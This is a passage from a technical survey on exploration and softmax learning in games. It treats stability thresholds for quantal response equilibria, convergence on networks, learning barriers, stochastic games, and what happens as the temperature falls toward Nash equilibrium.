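One solution is μ = −1 − T, which describes a deviation that dies out. The other two are μ = ½ − T ± 0.87i, which describe a spiral. The spiral shrinks if T is above 0.5 and grows if T is below 0.5.

The logit dynamics have the same threshold, because the two rules agree on the stability of a QRE when all players learn at the same rate. Under the logit dynamics, the spiral grows at the rate 1/(2T) − 1. In this game, less exploration stops the learners from reaching an equilibrium that they would find if they explored more, and it brings them no closer to Nash equilibrium.

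In a ring of n players with one mismatcher, the spiral under Q-learning grows at the rate cos(π/n) − T, so it grows only when T is below the threshold cos(π/n). With two players, the game is ordinary matching pennies and the threshold is 0. The threshold is 0.5 for three players, 0.71 for four and 0.81 for five, and it approaches 1 as the ring gets longer.

Below the threshold, the learners move away from even mixing until they reach a cycle. At T = 0.4, an approximation that keeps only the oscillation's main frequency gives a period of about 9 time units, with each player's probability of heads swinging between 0.11 and 0.89. Each player earns about 0.18 per round on average while cycling, compared with 0 at the equilibrium.

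Benaïm and Hirsch (1999), in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games*, proved that the actual random process behaves in the same way. They studied stochastic fictitious play with general random shocks, and their conditions concern the probability density of the difference between a player's two shocks. If the product of the three players' densities at zero is greater than 1/8, the frequencies of past play have zero probability of converging to the equilibrium. If the densities are also smooth enough, as they are for softmax, the frequencies almost surely approach a periodic cycle. If every player's density instead stays below 1/2 over the whole range of possible payoff differences, the frequencies almost surely converge to the equilibrium.

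For some kinds of noise, there is a range of cases that neither of these two conditions covers, but softmax has no such range. The softmax density is highest at zero, where it equals 1/(4T), so both conditions have the same threshold, T = 0.5.

Even the averages fail to converge here, unlike in ordinary matching pennies without exploration. Fictitious players respond to their opponents' entire history, so each new round has less influence as the history grows. At T = 0.4, the frequencies of heads swing between roughly 0.3 and 0.7, and each cycle multiplies the total number of rounds played by about 38. A simulation of a few thousand rounds would therefore show only two or three cycles, and an observer could mistake the slow drift for convergence.

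### Which two-player equilibria are stable

As mentioned earlier, Hofbauer and Hopkins proved that, for two players, only rescaled zero-sum games can have an isolated equilibrium that uses every action and is stable under every form of small noise. Their proof examines small deviations from the equilibrium. When the noise has size ε, they grow or shrink at rates given by the real parts of

μ/ε − 1,

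where the numbers μ depend on the payoffs and the shape of the noise. The numbers μ always add up to zero, because no player's own mix affects what that player's actions earn. Either all of them therefore have real part zero, or at least one has a positive real part. In the second case, μ/ε outgrows the 1 as the noise shrinks, and the equilibrium becomes unstable. In a rescaled zero-sum game, all the real parts are zero whatever the form of the noise. For any other game, Hofbauer and Hopkins construct a cost function that makes one of them positive.

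The theorem doesn't imply that softmax learners fail in every game outside this class. Some games with three actions per player have mixed equilibria that are stable under one form of noise and unstable under another. Hofbauer and Hopkins's construction also needs the full range of cost functions, and they only conjecture that random shocks to payoffs would be enough. But another of their results, which covers softmax, shows that if both players have the same payoff matrix and the same noise, a mixed equilibrium is unstable at low temperature in all but exceptional cases, such as zero-sum games.

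### Shapley's game and chaos

In 1964, Lloyd Shapley gave the classic example of two learners who never settle. The row player wants to match the column player, and the column player wants to be one step behind the row player in the cycle 1, 2, 3, 1.

| | **Column plays 1** | **Column plays 2** | **Column plays 3** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
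| **Row plays 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If both play 1, column prefers to switch to 3. Row then prefers 3, column then prefers 2, and the switching continues through the six cells in which one player earns 1. Players who follow this cycle largely avoid the three cells in which neither earns anything, so each can earn up to one half on average. At the equilibrium, where both mix evenly, each earns only a third. The game is not a rescaled zero-sum game, and the calculation used for Jordan's game shows that mixing evenly is unstable for softmax Q-learners when T is below 1/6.

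Other games produce chaos, in which paths never repeat and paths that start almost together end up unrelated. Hussain and colleagues use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which Yuzuru Sato and co-authors had reported chaotic learning in 2002. A win pays 1 and a loss −1, but a tie pays one player 0.01 and the other −0.05. The game is almost zero-sum, and very little exploration stabilises it. Playing all three moves with equal probability is unstable only when T is below about 0.007.

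### Why enough exploration always works

In any finite game, learners converge to a single QRE if the temperature is high enough, because the learning process is then a contraction, meaning that any two learning paths approach each other.

Imagine two copies of the same group of Q-learners that start with different estimates, and let Δ be the largest difference between corresponding estimates. At temperature T, a difference of Δ can shift at most Δ/(2T) of a player's probability from some actions to others. Suppose that a single opponent who changes action can change what any of the player's actions earns by at most δ, and that m opponents affect the player. The payoffs in the two copies then differ by at most mδΔ/(2T). Because each estimate moves towards the current payoff, the largest difference shrinks whenever mδΔ/(2T) is smaller than Δ, which means whenever

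T > mδ/2.

All paths then converge to one another at an exponential rate. A group that starts at a QRE stays there, so every other group must converge to that QRE, and there cannot be a second one. The bound does not depend on the number of actions, and it depends on the number of players only through m. In Jordan's game m is 1 and δ is 2, so any temperature above 1 is enough for a ring of any length.

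A different measure of distance gives the exact threshold. For zero-sum games, the proof of convergence used the divergence D of the current strategies from a QRE. In other games, the payoff terms in dD/dt do not cancel, but exploration can outweigh them. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the differences between the players' probabilities of heads and one half. In Jordan's game, the payoff terms are

4(d₁d₂ + d₂d₃ − d₃d₁),

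which is never more than 2(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²), because the difference between the two is 2(d₁ − d₂ + d₃)². Exploration lowers D at a rate of at least 4T(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²). D therefore falls from every starting point if T is above 0.5, exactly the temperature below which the equilibrium is unstable.

The same argument applies to the other two games. The last column of the table gives the temperature required by Hussain and colleagues' general theorem, described below.

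| Game | Even mixing is unstable below | Learners settle from any start above | General theorem requires more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Shapley's game | 0.167 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with unequal ties | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In Shapley's game, even mixing is stable between 0.167 and 0.25, but the argument does not exclude a cycle farther away.

### Players, links and the exploration they need

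Hussain and colleagues consider networks in which each agent plays a two-player game with each of its neighbors and uses the same strategy against all of them. They prove that smooth Q-learning converges to a unique QRE if every agent's temperature satisfies any of three conditions.

The first condition requires T to exceed δ times the agent's number of neighbors, which is twice the bound from the contraction argument above. The second uses the intensity of identical interests, which measures how far the games on the links depart from zero-sum. It is the largest norm of A + Bᵀ over all links, where A and B are the payoff matrices of the two agents on a link. T must exceed half this intensity times the largest number of links any agent has. The third condition applies when every link carries the same game, and replaces that largest number of links with the largest eigenvalue of the network's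 adjacency matrix.

The intensity of Shapley's game is 2, so the third condition requires the following temperatures when every link carries that game.

| Network | 5 agents | 15 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, with two neighbors each | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Star, with one agent linked to all the others | 2 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| Every agent linked to every other | 4 | 14 | 99 |

In simulations, the lowest temperature at which learning converged followed the same pattern. As agents were added, it stayed the same in rings, rose linearly in fully connected networks, and rose more slowly in stars. Adding agents therefore makes learning less stable mainly by adding links.

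Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, extended this to networks with random links. If each pair of the N agents is linked with probability p, the largest eigenvalue is, with probability at least 1 − ε, no greater than

(N − 1)p + √(2(N − 1)p(1 − p) ln(2N/ε)) + (2/3) ln(2N/ε).

The first term is the expected number of links per agent. To guarantee convergence, the temperature must exceed this bound times the intensity.

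Suppose 150 agents play a rock-paper-scissors variant with an intensity of 0.2. If 5 per cent of pairs are linked, each agent has about 7.5 neighbors, and a temperature of 4.9 is enough for the agents to settle with a probability of at least 95 per cent. If everyone is linked, the corresponding temperature is 29.8. With 15,000 agents and the same number of neighbors each, it is only 6.1.

The simulations by Leonte and colleagues suggest that agents need much less exploration than the theorem requires. In this game, temperatures below 2 were enough for learning to settle even with more than 150 agents when 5 per cent of pairs were linked, but with 75 per cent linked, learning at such temperatures could fail to settle with as few as 25. The agents used the exact average payoff of every action, so the results do not cover the delays that make plain Q-learning oscillate even in the prisoner's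 dilemma.

### Typical behavior in large random games

These theorems guarantee convergence even in the worst case. To find out what usually happens, physicists have studied games whose payoffs are random numbers. Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer studied two-player games of this kind in 2013, and James Sanders joined them in 2018 to study games with more players. Both papers concentrated on competitive games, in which one player's gain tends to be another's loss, and found that chaos is common when the players explore little.

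*Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* extends the method to games in which the players' payoffs tend to rise together. Each payoff comes from a normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between two players' payoffs for the same combination of actions. Above a critical temperature, learners reach the same QRE from every starting point. Below it, they behave chaotically if ρ is negative, occasionally cycle if ρ is near zero, and settle at one of several QRE if ρ is positive. Learners can therefore settle even when no single QRE is globally stable.

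For a large number of players k, the paper's curves suggest that the critical temperature is

T_crit = (1 + ρ)√(e(k − 1)).

With uncorrelated payoffs, the threshold is 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three and 4.95 for ten. Players with identical payoffs need about twice as much exploration. For two players with exactly opposed payoffs, ρ is −1 and the threshold is zero, as expected for a zero-sum game.

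These temperatures are relative to the typical payoff difference between a player's actions, which shrinks when the opponents spread their choices over more actions. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, two players with uncorrelated payoffs need a temperature of about 0.23 to settle when they have 50 actions each, but only 0.12 when they have 200. More actions therefore lower the temperature needed in random games, but not its ratio to the typical payoff difference.

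The formula describes games in the limit of very many actions. The paper tested it on 40 random games at each setting, with 100 starting points per game. In these smaller games, the formula tended to overestimate the critical temperature, especially when the correlation was near zero.

### Barriers to learning

Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, argues that instability can interrupt the process by which players become more precise with experience. Economists often expect this process to bring behavior close to a Nash equilibrium. Experience improves a player's estimates only while the other players' behavior is stable, so if greater precision makes behavior unstable, players can no longer learn to be more precise.

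In Compte's model, precision starts at zero, where everyone chooses uniformly among their actions, and rises in small steps. At each step, all the players repeatedly switch to their softmax responses to one another's latest strategies. If they converge to a stable QRE, precision rises again. The barrier is the last precision at which they converge to one.

The simplest example is a symmetric game with four actions. The table shows what a player earns, depending on the opponent's action.

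| | **Against 1** | **Against 2** | **Against 3** | **Against 4** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 0 | 0 | 2 | θ |
| **Action 2** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Action 3** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Action 4** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

For any θ below 1, both players choosing action 4 is a Nash equilibrium, and either player would do worse by switching alone. Action 1 is never better than action 4, but when θ is close to 1, players who are not very precise choose the two almost equally often. This makes action 2 attractive, which makes action 3 attractive, which brings the players back to action 4.

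At θ = 0.9, the responses converge up to a precision of 2.42, at which players choose action 4 only 30 per cent of the time. They then fail to converge until precision passes 29, where the equilibrium at action 4 becomes stable. Players who started with a precision of 30 might learn this equilibrium, but players who improve gradually get stuck long before they reach that precision. At θ = 0.7, the unstable range is only from 2.62 to 7.24, and at θ = 0.49 there is no unstable range.

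The unstable range is also wide in a version of the centipede game. Two players each choose a date between 1 and 100, and the game stops at the earlier date, t, with a pie worth t. The player who stops first receives 70 per cent, and they share equally if they choose the same date. Each wants to stop slightly before the other, so in Nash equilibrium they stop very early. But the responses converge only up to a precision of 0.3, where the most likely date is 42. At precisions from 0.31 to 29.9, they cycle. At a precision of 10, for example, the best date falls step by step from 60 to 3 and then jumps back to 60.

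These barriers depend heavily on the assumption that players switch fully to each new response. In ordinary matching pennies, players who switch fully stop converging once T falls below 1, whereas gradual learners converge at every positive temperature. In Jordan's game, full switching doubles the critical temperature from 0.5 to 1. Compte acknowledges that gradual adjustment would allow higher precision. One advantage of the model over a QRE with a fixed temperature is that multiplying all the payoffs by the same number changes the precision at the barrier but not the predicted behavior.

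### Exploration when actions change the environment

When actions also affect what happens next, learning can be chaotic even in a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies actor–critic learners, which have one component that estimates the values of actions and another that adjusts the policy. In the model, the estimates adapt much faster than the policies, so the values are accurate for the current behavior. An entropy bonus with weight T produces exploration, and the rest points again satisfy the softmax formula.

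The first game is a version of matching pennies with two states. The winner of each round earns 1 and the loser 0. In one state the first player wins by matching, and in the other by mismatching. The state changes whenever the first player shows heads. Without exploration and with a discount factor of 0, the policies follow closed cycles. At a discount factor of 0.95 they become chaotic, and changing the initial probabilities by 0.001 eventually produces completely different paths.

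With T = 0.1, the chaos disappeared at every discount factor Geng and colleagues tested. At a discount factor of 0.95, all ten randomly chosen starting points led to even mixing. They also generalized the test used above for Jordan's game, proving that a rest point is exponentially stable if and only if T is greater than the fastest rate at which the values' responses to the policies would amplify a small deviation.

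The second game is a prisoner's dilemma in which any defection degrades the environment. In the healthy environment, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 5. In the degraded environment, both players receive nothing, and the chance of recovery is only 5 per cent per round. Solving the rest-point condition at a discount factor of 0.9 gives the following probabilities of cooperating in the healthy environment.

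| T | Stable rest points |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 and 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.52 and 1.00 |
| 5.5 | 0.51 |

At T = 0.5, cooperation attracts only about half of starting policies. Players who start with the same probability of cooperating reach cooperation only if that probability is above 0.47. At T = 1.5, Geng and colleagues found that learners reach cooperation from every start. Players who would otherwise mostly defect cooperate by chance often enough to keep the environment healthy for longer, which makes cooperation worth more. With still more exploration, accidental defections degrade the environment so often that a second stable rest point appears, where players cooperate about half the time. At T = 5.5, it is the only one left.

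## When lowering the temperature to zero recovers Nash equilibrium

Exploration shifts the rest points of learning away from Nash equilibrium, but reducing it until almost none is left can bring them back toward one. If every player's temperature falls to zero and the corresponding QRE converge, their limit is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not determine which Nash equilibrium the QRE approach. Because it covers only rest points, it also does not establish whether learners follow the QRE there or how fast the temperature may fall.

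### Why the limit is a Nash equilibrium

If a sequence of QRE converges to a profile x\* as their temperatures fall to zero, then x\* is a Nash equilibrium. At a QRE with temperature T, no player can gain more than T ln n by deviating, where n is the largest number of actions any player has. Exploitability, the most any player can gain by deviating, therefore goes to zero along the sequence. It varies continuously with the strategies, because payoffs do, so it is also zero at x\*, and no player can gain by deviating from x\*.

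The sequence may fail to converge, for example if it alternates between profiles near the stag equilibrium and profiles near the hare equilibrium of a stag hunt. But the set of strategy profiles is closed and bounded, so some subsequence converges, and the argument applies to that subsequence.

Goeree and colleagues credit the result to McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove it for random shocks with any shape of distribution. If the shocks concentrate at zero and the rest points of the perturbed dynamics converge, the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

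### Which Nash equilibria the limit can reach

Some Nash equilibria, however, are not the limit of any QRE. Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical equilibrium*, use a game in which both players earn 1 if both choose their first action and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second action is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone. But the first action is never worse, so softmax players choose it at least half the time at every temperature.

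*A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games* (Yi, 1999) points out that a strict equilibrium, in which every player would lose by switching alone, is always a limit of quantal response equilibria (QRE) as the temperature falls to zero. Given any small region around the strict equilibrium, the softmax response to every profile in the region stays inside it once the temperature is low enough, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the region contains a QRE.

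Equilibria in which some players are indifferent are less predictable. In the minority game, three players each choose left or right, and a player who is alone on a side wins 1. If one player always goes left and another always goes right, the third cannot win, so the result is a Nash equilibrium however the third player mixes. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) proves that only three of these equilibria are limits of QRE: the third player always goes left, always goes right, or mixes evenly. Convergence to the first two is slow. At T = 0.01, each of the two players who share a side still chooses the other side 3.4 per cent of the time.

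The limit can also include actions that a careful player would avoid. In another of Velez and Brown's games, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Column plays first | Column plays second |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays first** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Row plays second** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Column's first action is always better, so column plays it in every Nash equilibrium, and row is then indifferent. Row's second action is weakly dominated, meaning that it is never better than the first and sometimes worse. If column plays its second action with probability q, row's first action is better by 2q. A softmax row player's choice depends on 2q/T. Column's second action gives it a payoff at least 1 lower than its first, so q is at most about exp(−1/T), which shrinks much faster than T. As T goes to zero, 2q/T therefore does too, and row's probability of playing each action approaches one half. Row plays the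 first action with probability 0.567 at T = 1, 0.519 at T = 0.5 and 0.501 at T = 0.25.

This limit fails Selten's trembling-hand test. If the column player makes mistakes at all, the row player's second action is strictly worse, so row must give it up entirely to pass. According to Velez and Brown, McKelvey and Palfrey's paper had examples of limits with weakly dominated actions. Chen and Dang (2020), in *An extension of quantal response equilibrium and determination of perfect equilibrium*, avoid the problem by applying the logit rule to a perturbed version of the game, which gives a path that leads to a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

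The form of the noise matters too. In a third game from Velez and Brown, it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to choose action 2. Near this equilibrium, action 1 is slightly better than action 2 unless the opponent sometimes chooses a third action, which lowers the opponent's own payoff by about 7 and makes a player who chose action 1 lose an additional amount c. When c is above 1, the equilibrium is a limit of regular QRE, because the regularity conditions let players choose the third action almost as often as action 1. It is never a limit of logit QRE, because softmax makes the third action too rare at low temperature to keep players from choosing action 1.

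### The principal branch

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that the logit version selects a single Nash equilibrium in generic games, meaning all but a negligible set. At infinite temperature, where precision is zero, the only QRE is uniform play. As precision rises from zero, this QRE changes continuously, tracing a curve called the principal branch. In a generic game, the solutions of the QRE equations form smooth curves that cannot split or end at a finite, positive precision. The principal branch cannot return to zero precision either, because the only solution there is uniform play, where the branch began. It must therefore continue to infinite precision, where it reaches a Nash equilibrium.

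One of the special cases is a game in which two players each earn 1 for matching on either of two actions. Mixing evenly between the actions is a QRE at every temperature, but at T = 0.5 two other paths split off from it, one towards each action. A small bonus for matching on one of the actions removes the tie, and the branch then bends towards that action.

In a symmetric coordination game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is better against an even mix, so even mixing is not a QRE at any finite temperature. The principal branch starts towards the risk-dominant action, and the probability of that action therefore stays above one half. In the mixed Nash equilibrium that probability is below one half, so the branch has to end at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the temperature falls to zero. Turocy proved in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium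 correspondence* (2005) that the same holds in two-by-two games for any form of quantal response that satisfies a monotonicity property.

Some such condition is necessary, because the branch can miss the risk-dominant equilibrium when the players' payoffs have different scales. Suppose that row earns 0.9 if both play the first action and 0.1 if both play the second, that column earns 0.2 and 0.8, and that both earn nothing if they differ. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is larger. This product is 0.18 for the first action and 0.08 for the second, so the first is risk-dominant, and the principal branch leads to it. Multiplying column's payoffs by 10 changes neither the Nash equilibria nor which one is risk-dominant. But column now reacts strongly to the even mixing at the start of the branch and switches to the second action,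 and row follows, so the branch leads to the second equilibrium instead.

Which equilibrium the branch reaches also depends on how the modeller lists the actions. In the stag hunt where a lone hare hunter earns 3, hunting the stag is better if the partner does so more than 40 per cent of the time. With two actions, uniform play means hunting the stag half the time, so the branch leads to the stag. If the modeller lists two kinds of hare with identical payoffs, uniform play means hunting the stag only a third of the time, and the branch leads to hares instead.

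In games with a continuum of equilibria, noise can select one regardless of where play starts. Yi studied games in which each player chooses an effort x and earns am − b(m − x)² + c, where m is the minimum, the median or another order statistic of everyone's efforts. Any common effort is a Nash equilibrium, but as noise goes to zero, logit equilibria converge only to the highest effort. When m is the minimum and noise is small, all efforts are close together, so exceeding the minimum barely lowers a player's payoff, while the player with the lowest effort gains by raising it. But in experiments with groups of nine by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, play converged to the group's initial median, which was usually inefficient.

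### Following the branch by computer

Following the principal branch is a practical way to compute a Nash equilibrium. Gambit traces the branch with a predictor-corrector procedure. From a known QRE, it calculates the branch's direction, takes a step that way, and corrects the small error with Newton's method. At high precision the branch changes little, so Gambit takes larger steps. It stops when the largest gain from deviating is a small enough fraction of the gap between the game's highest and lowest payoffs.

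The program cannot simply raise the precision and solve again at every step, because the branch may turn back. It does so in the earlier game with one Nash equilibrium and an extra rest point, where action 1's advantage is y + 0.1 for row and x − 0.8 for column. Multiplying column's payoffs by 15 lets a single temperature apply to both players, and the principal branch then runs as follows.

| Position on the branch | T | Row plays 1 (x) | Column plays 1 (y) |
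|---|---|---|---|
| Start | infinite | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| | 1 | 0.529 | 0.017 |
| Extra rest point | 0.3 | 0.583 | 0.00002 |
| First turn | 0.087 | 0.766 | 0.003 |
| Unstable | 0.3 | 0.781 | 0.282 |
| Second turn | 0.52 | 0.853 | 0.82 |
| Near Nash equilibrium | 0.3 | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Between the two turns, the temperature rises along the branch, so learners whose temperature only falls cannot follow this part. If they cool slowly from a high temperature, they stay near the extra rest point until it vanishes at a temperature of 0.087, then jump to the rest point near the Nash equilibrium. In this game they end up where the branch does, but in other games such a jump could take them to a different equilibrium.

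Games with a sequence of moves are difficult because their payoff tables are so large. A strategy in the usual table is a complete plan for every situation, so a player with 20 decision points and two actions at each has about a million strategies. Hou (2026), in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, instead uses the sequences of actions a player can take, and this player has only 41. The method weights payoffs by 1 − t and an entropy term by t, then follows a path as t falls from 1 to 0. Every point on the path corresponds to a logit QRE, and the endpoint is a Nash equilibrium. The path can start from any profile, so the method can be used to look for equilibria other than the one reached from uniform play.

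### Three cold limits in the stag hunt

Learning can select a different equilibrium from the one the principal branch leads to. The next table shows each hunter's probability of hunting the stag under three procedures when the lone hare hunter earns 3. The first follows the principal branch. The second starts Q-learners near joint hare hunting and lets them settle at the given temperature. The third observes the very long run of Blume's process, in which players hold one action at a time and revise in turn.

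| T | Principal branch | Learners started near hare | Blume's process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.715 |
| 0.7 | 0.985 | 0.117 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.022 | 0.879 |
| 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.966 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

All three limits are Nash equilibria, but the learners who started near hares end at the worse equilibrium. As T falls, the Gibbs distribution of Blume's process concentrates on the action profile with the highest potential, which in this game is joint stag hunting. If the lone hare hunter earns 5 instead, joint hare hunting has the highest potential and is risk-dominant, so both Blume's process and the principal branch lead to the worse outcome.

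The limit of Blume's process also depends on letting time run to infinity before the temperature falls to zero. The hunters can leave joint hare hunting only if one of them tries the stag alone, which becomes extremely rare as T falls. Starting from joint hare hunting, the process takes an average of about 110 revisions to reach joint stag hunting at T = 0.5, about 44,000 at T = 0.2, and nearly a billion at T = 0.1. Over any fixed number of revisions, players at a low enough temperature will almost certainly stay where they started.

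For Q-learners too, it matters whether T goes to zero before or after learning has run its course. In matching pennies, learners at any positive temperature eventually mix evenly, so the limit as T falls is the Nash equilibrium, whereas learners who start with T = 0 circle that equilibrium forever.

### When only one player stops exploring

The theorem requires every player's temperature to fall to zero. If only the column player's does, column's strategy becomes an exact best response to a row player who still explores. The limit is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which row still receives an entropy bonus.

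The result can be surprising. In the zero-sum game of the earlier section, both players show heads with probability 0.4 at the Nash equilibrium. Suppose row keeps a temperature of 1 while column's falls to zero. In the limit column still mixes, so its two actions must have equal payoffs, which requires row to show heads with probability exactly 0.4. For a softmax row player to do that, column's probability y has to satisfy

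ln(0.4/0.6) = 5y − 2,

which gives y = 0.319. The player who still explores therefore uses the Nash strategy, and the one who has stopped does not. Row earns the game's value of 0.2 but could earn 0.362 by always showing tails, so column's strategy is now easy to exploit.

### When learners leave the equilibrium as they cool

In Jordan's three-player game, the only QRE at any temperature is for each player to choose both actions with equal probability, so the limit as the temperature falls to zero is the Nash equilibrium. But learners who lower the temperature below T = 0.5 spiral away from it, and no cooling schedule can keep them at the equilibrium once random rewards disturb them.

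Cooling can hide this instability for a while. Suppose averaged learners start at T = 1 with slightly different estimates for heads and tails, and the temperature falls at a constant rate. The difference shrinks until T reaches 0.5 and then grows, but it does not regain its original size until T is about 0.2. A simulation without random rewards could therefore appear to have reached the equilibrium at temperatures where the equilibrium is already unstable.

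In the four-action game from Compte, the equilibrium is unstable only at intermediate precision. Compte's players do not get past this range because their precision rises only while behavior is stable. A designer who lowers the temperature on a fixed schedule can push learners through it to where the Nash equilibrium is stable again. But the learners are still cycling when they get there, and local stability does not guarantee that the cycling will stop.

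### When exploration stops after training

Practitioners often train with exploration and then have the program take its highest-valued action. This removes exploration all at once, whereas lowering the temperature gradually lets the players adapt to one another as exploration disappears.

Suppose the learners in the game with the extra rest point have settled at T = 0.3, where x is 0.583 and y is almost zero. Let column's action 2 always yield 0, so that action 1 yields 15(x − 0.8) on average. Column's estimates are then about −3.3 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and row's estimates favor action 1. If both become greedy, row plays action 1 and column plays action 2. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because column's action 1 yields 3 when row always plays action 1. Column's estimate was correct during training but became wrong when row stopped exploring. Even if column keeps updating its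 estimates, it never tries action 1 again, so it never discovers the change. Lowering the temperature slowly would have taken the same learners to the Nash equilibrium.

Greedy play cannot be a Nash equilibrium in a game without a pure equilibrium, unless ties lead the players to randomise. In the zero-sum game above, both players slightly prefer tails at the QRE for T = 1. If both become greedy, they always show tails, and column loses 1 every round when it could win 1 by showing heads. Greedy play is a Nash equilibrium when the QRE is close enough to a strict equilibrium that replacing each strategy with its most likely action does not change anyone's best response.

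### How fast the temperature may fall

Cooling can help averaged Q-learners in a stag hunt reach the better equilibrium only if the initial temperature is high enough. When a lone hare hunter earns 3, the hare-side QRE vanishes above T = 0.73. Hunters who start near it at T = 0.5 will stay with hares however slowly the temperature falls, because that QRE exists at every lower temperature. Hunters who start at T = 1 move towards the stag, but if their initial estimates are accurate for a partner who always hunts hares and the learning rate is 0.01, they need about 410 updates at T = 1 before the temperature can drop to 0.5 without sending them back to hares. When a lone hare hunter earns 5, slow cooling from a high temperature leads to hares instead, so it does not always reach the better equilibrium.

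In Blume's process, players can also escape an equilibrium through chance revisions. Suppose both hunters start by hunting hares at T = 0.5, and a player who hunts hares alone earns 3. They end up hunting the stag about 17 per cent of the time if the temperature falls by 1 per cent per revision, and about 80 per cent of the time if it falls by 0.1 per cent.

A logarithmic schedule can make escape certain, which no schedule of the previous kind can. If T = c/ln n at the n-th revision, the chance that a hunter tries the stag alone is about exp(−2/T) = n^(−2/c). When c is at least 2, these chances add up to infinity, so the hunters will eventually leave joint hare hunting. When c is smaller, the sum is finite and they may stay there forever. Bruce Hajek proved the general version in 1988 for simulated annealing, an optimisation method that imitates slow cooling. The constant must be at least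 the depth of the deepest trap, which in a potential game is how far the potential must fall before the players can reach a higher peak. The guarantee is of little practical use here, because with c = 2 the temperature takes 485 million revisions to reach 0.1.

Learners who see only their own rewards must also cool slowly enough to keep trying every action. Softmax chooses an action that looks worse by d with a probability of roughly exp(−d/T). Under the same logarithmic schedule, this probability is n^(−d/c) in round n, so the learner tries the action infinitely often only if c is at least d. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, setting c to 5 is always enough, because no two payoffs differ by more than 5. But after a million rounds the temperature is still 0.36, and two programs at the corresponding QRE cooperate about 5 per cent of the time.

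The log-barrier penalty that Fiegel and colleagues use in zero-sum games permits much faster cooling. It makes the probability of a worse action shrink in proportion to T instead of exponentially, so the learner keeps sampling that action even if T falls as t^(−1/4).

In fictitious play, players know the payoffs of actions they do not take, so they do not need to try those actions to learn about them. At temperature T, the expected payoff of a softmax response is within T ln n of the best response's, where n is again the number of actions. David Leslie and Edmund Collins proved in 2006 that fictitious play converges to the set of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games and in potential games if responses approach best responses, so the temperature can go to zero at any speed. Their 2005 work on Q-learning instead concerns exploration that persists, and Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues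 (2026) cite it in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* for convergence to QRE, not to Nash equilibrium.

### Keeping exploration and changing the updates

Martucci and colleagues keep exploration fixed instead of lowering it. Their agents play games with several states and use epsilon-greedy exploration with a constant ε. The agents learn in batches and keep their policies unchanged within each batch. During a batch, each agent uses Expected SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that values actions on the assumption that the agent will keep exploring. When an agent revises its policy after a batch, it moves the estimates that guide its choices a fraction α of the way towards the newly learned ones. In an earlier method by Gürdal Arslan and Serdar Yüksel, two of Martucci's co-authors, agents switched to the new best response at once.

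The paper proves convergence in weakly acyclic games, where agents can reach an equilibrium from any starting point by switching to best responses one at a time. The batches must be long enough, but ε can be any value between 0 and 1, whereas the earlier method required it to be small. The agents converge to an ε-greedy Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's preferred actions are best given that everyone continues to explore.

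When players at such an equilibrium stop exploring, their greedy play may not be a Nash equilibrium either. In the game with the extra rest point, row always prefers action 1, but at ε = 0.5 it plays that action only 75 per cent of the time. Column prefers action 1 only if row plays action 1 more than 80 per cent of the time, so it prefers action 2, and greedy play is again not a Nash equilibrium. For any ε below 0.4, column prefers action 1, and the preferred actions form the Nash equilibrium.

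Martucci and colleagues also show that the size of the updates can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents remember the previous round. For a middle range of discount factors, there are two equilibria: both agents always defect, or both play "grim trigger", which cooperates until someone defects. The update fraction α does not change these equilibria, but it changes how many starting points lead to each. When α is small, an agent's estimates must move a long way before its preferred action changes, and how soon this happens depends on the difference between the values they are moving towards. As α falls, more starting points lead to the equilibrium that these differences favor, which can be cooperation or defection. In simulations, the calculated bounds held for small α, and the value differences still predicted the outcome at intermediate α.
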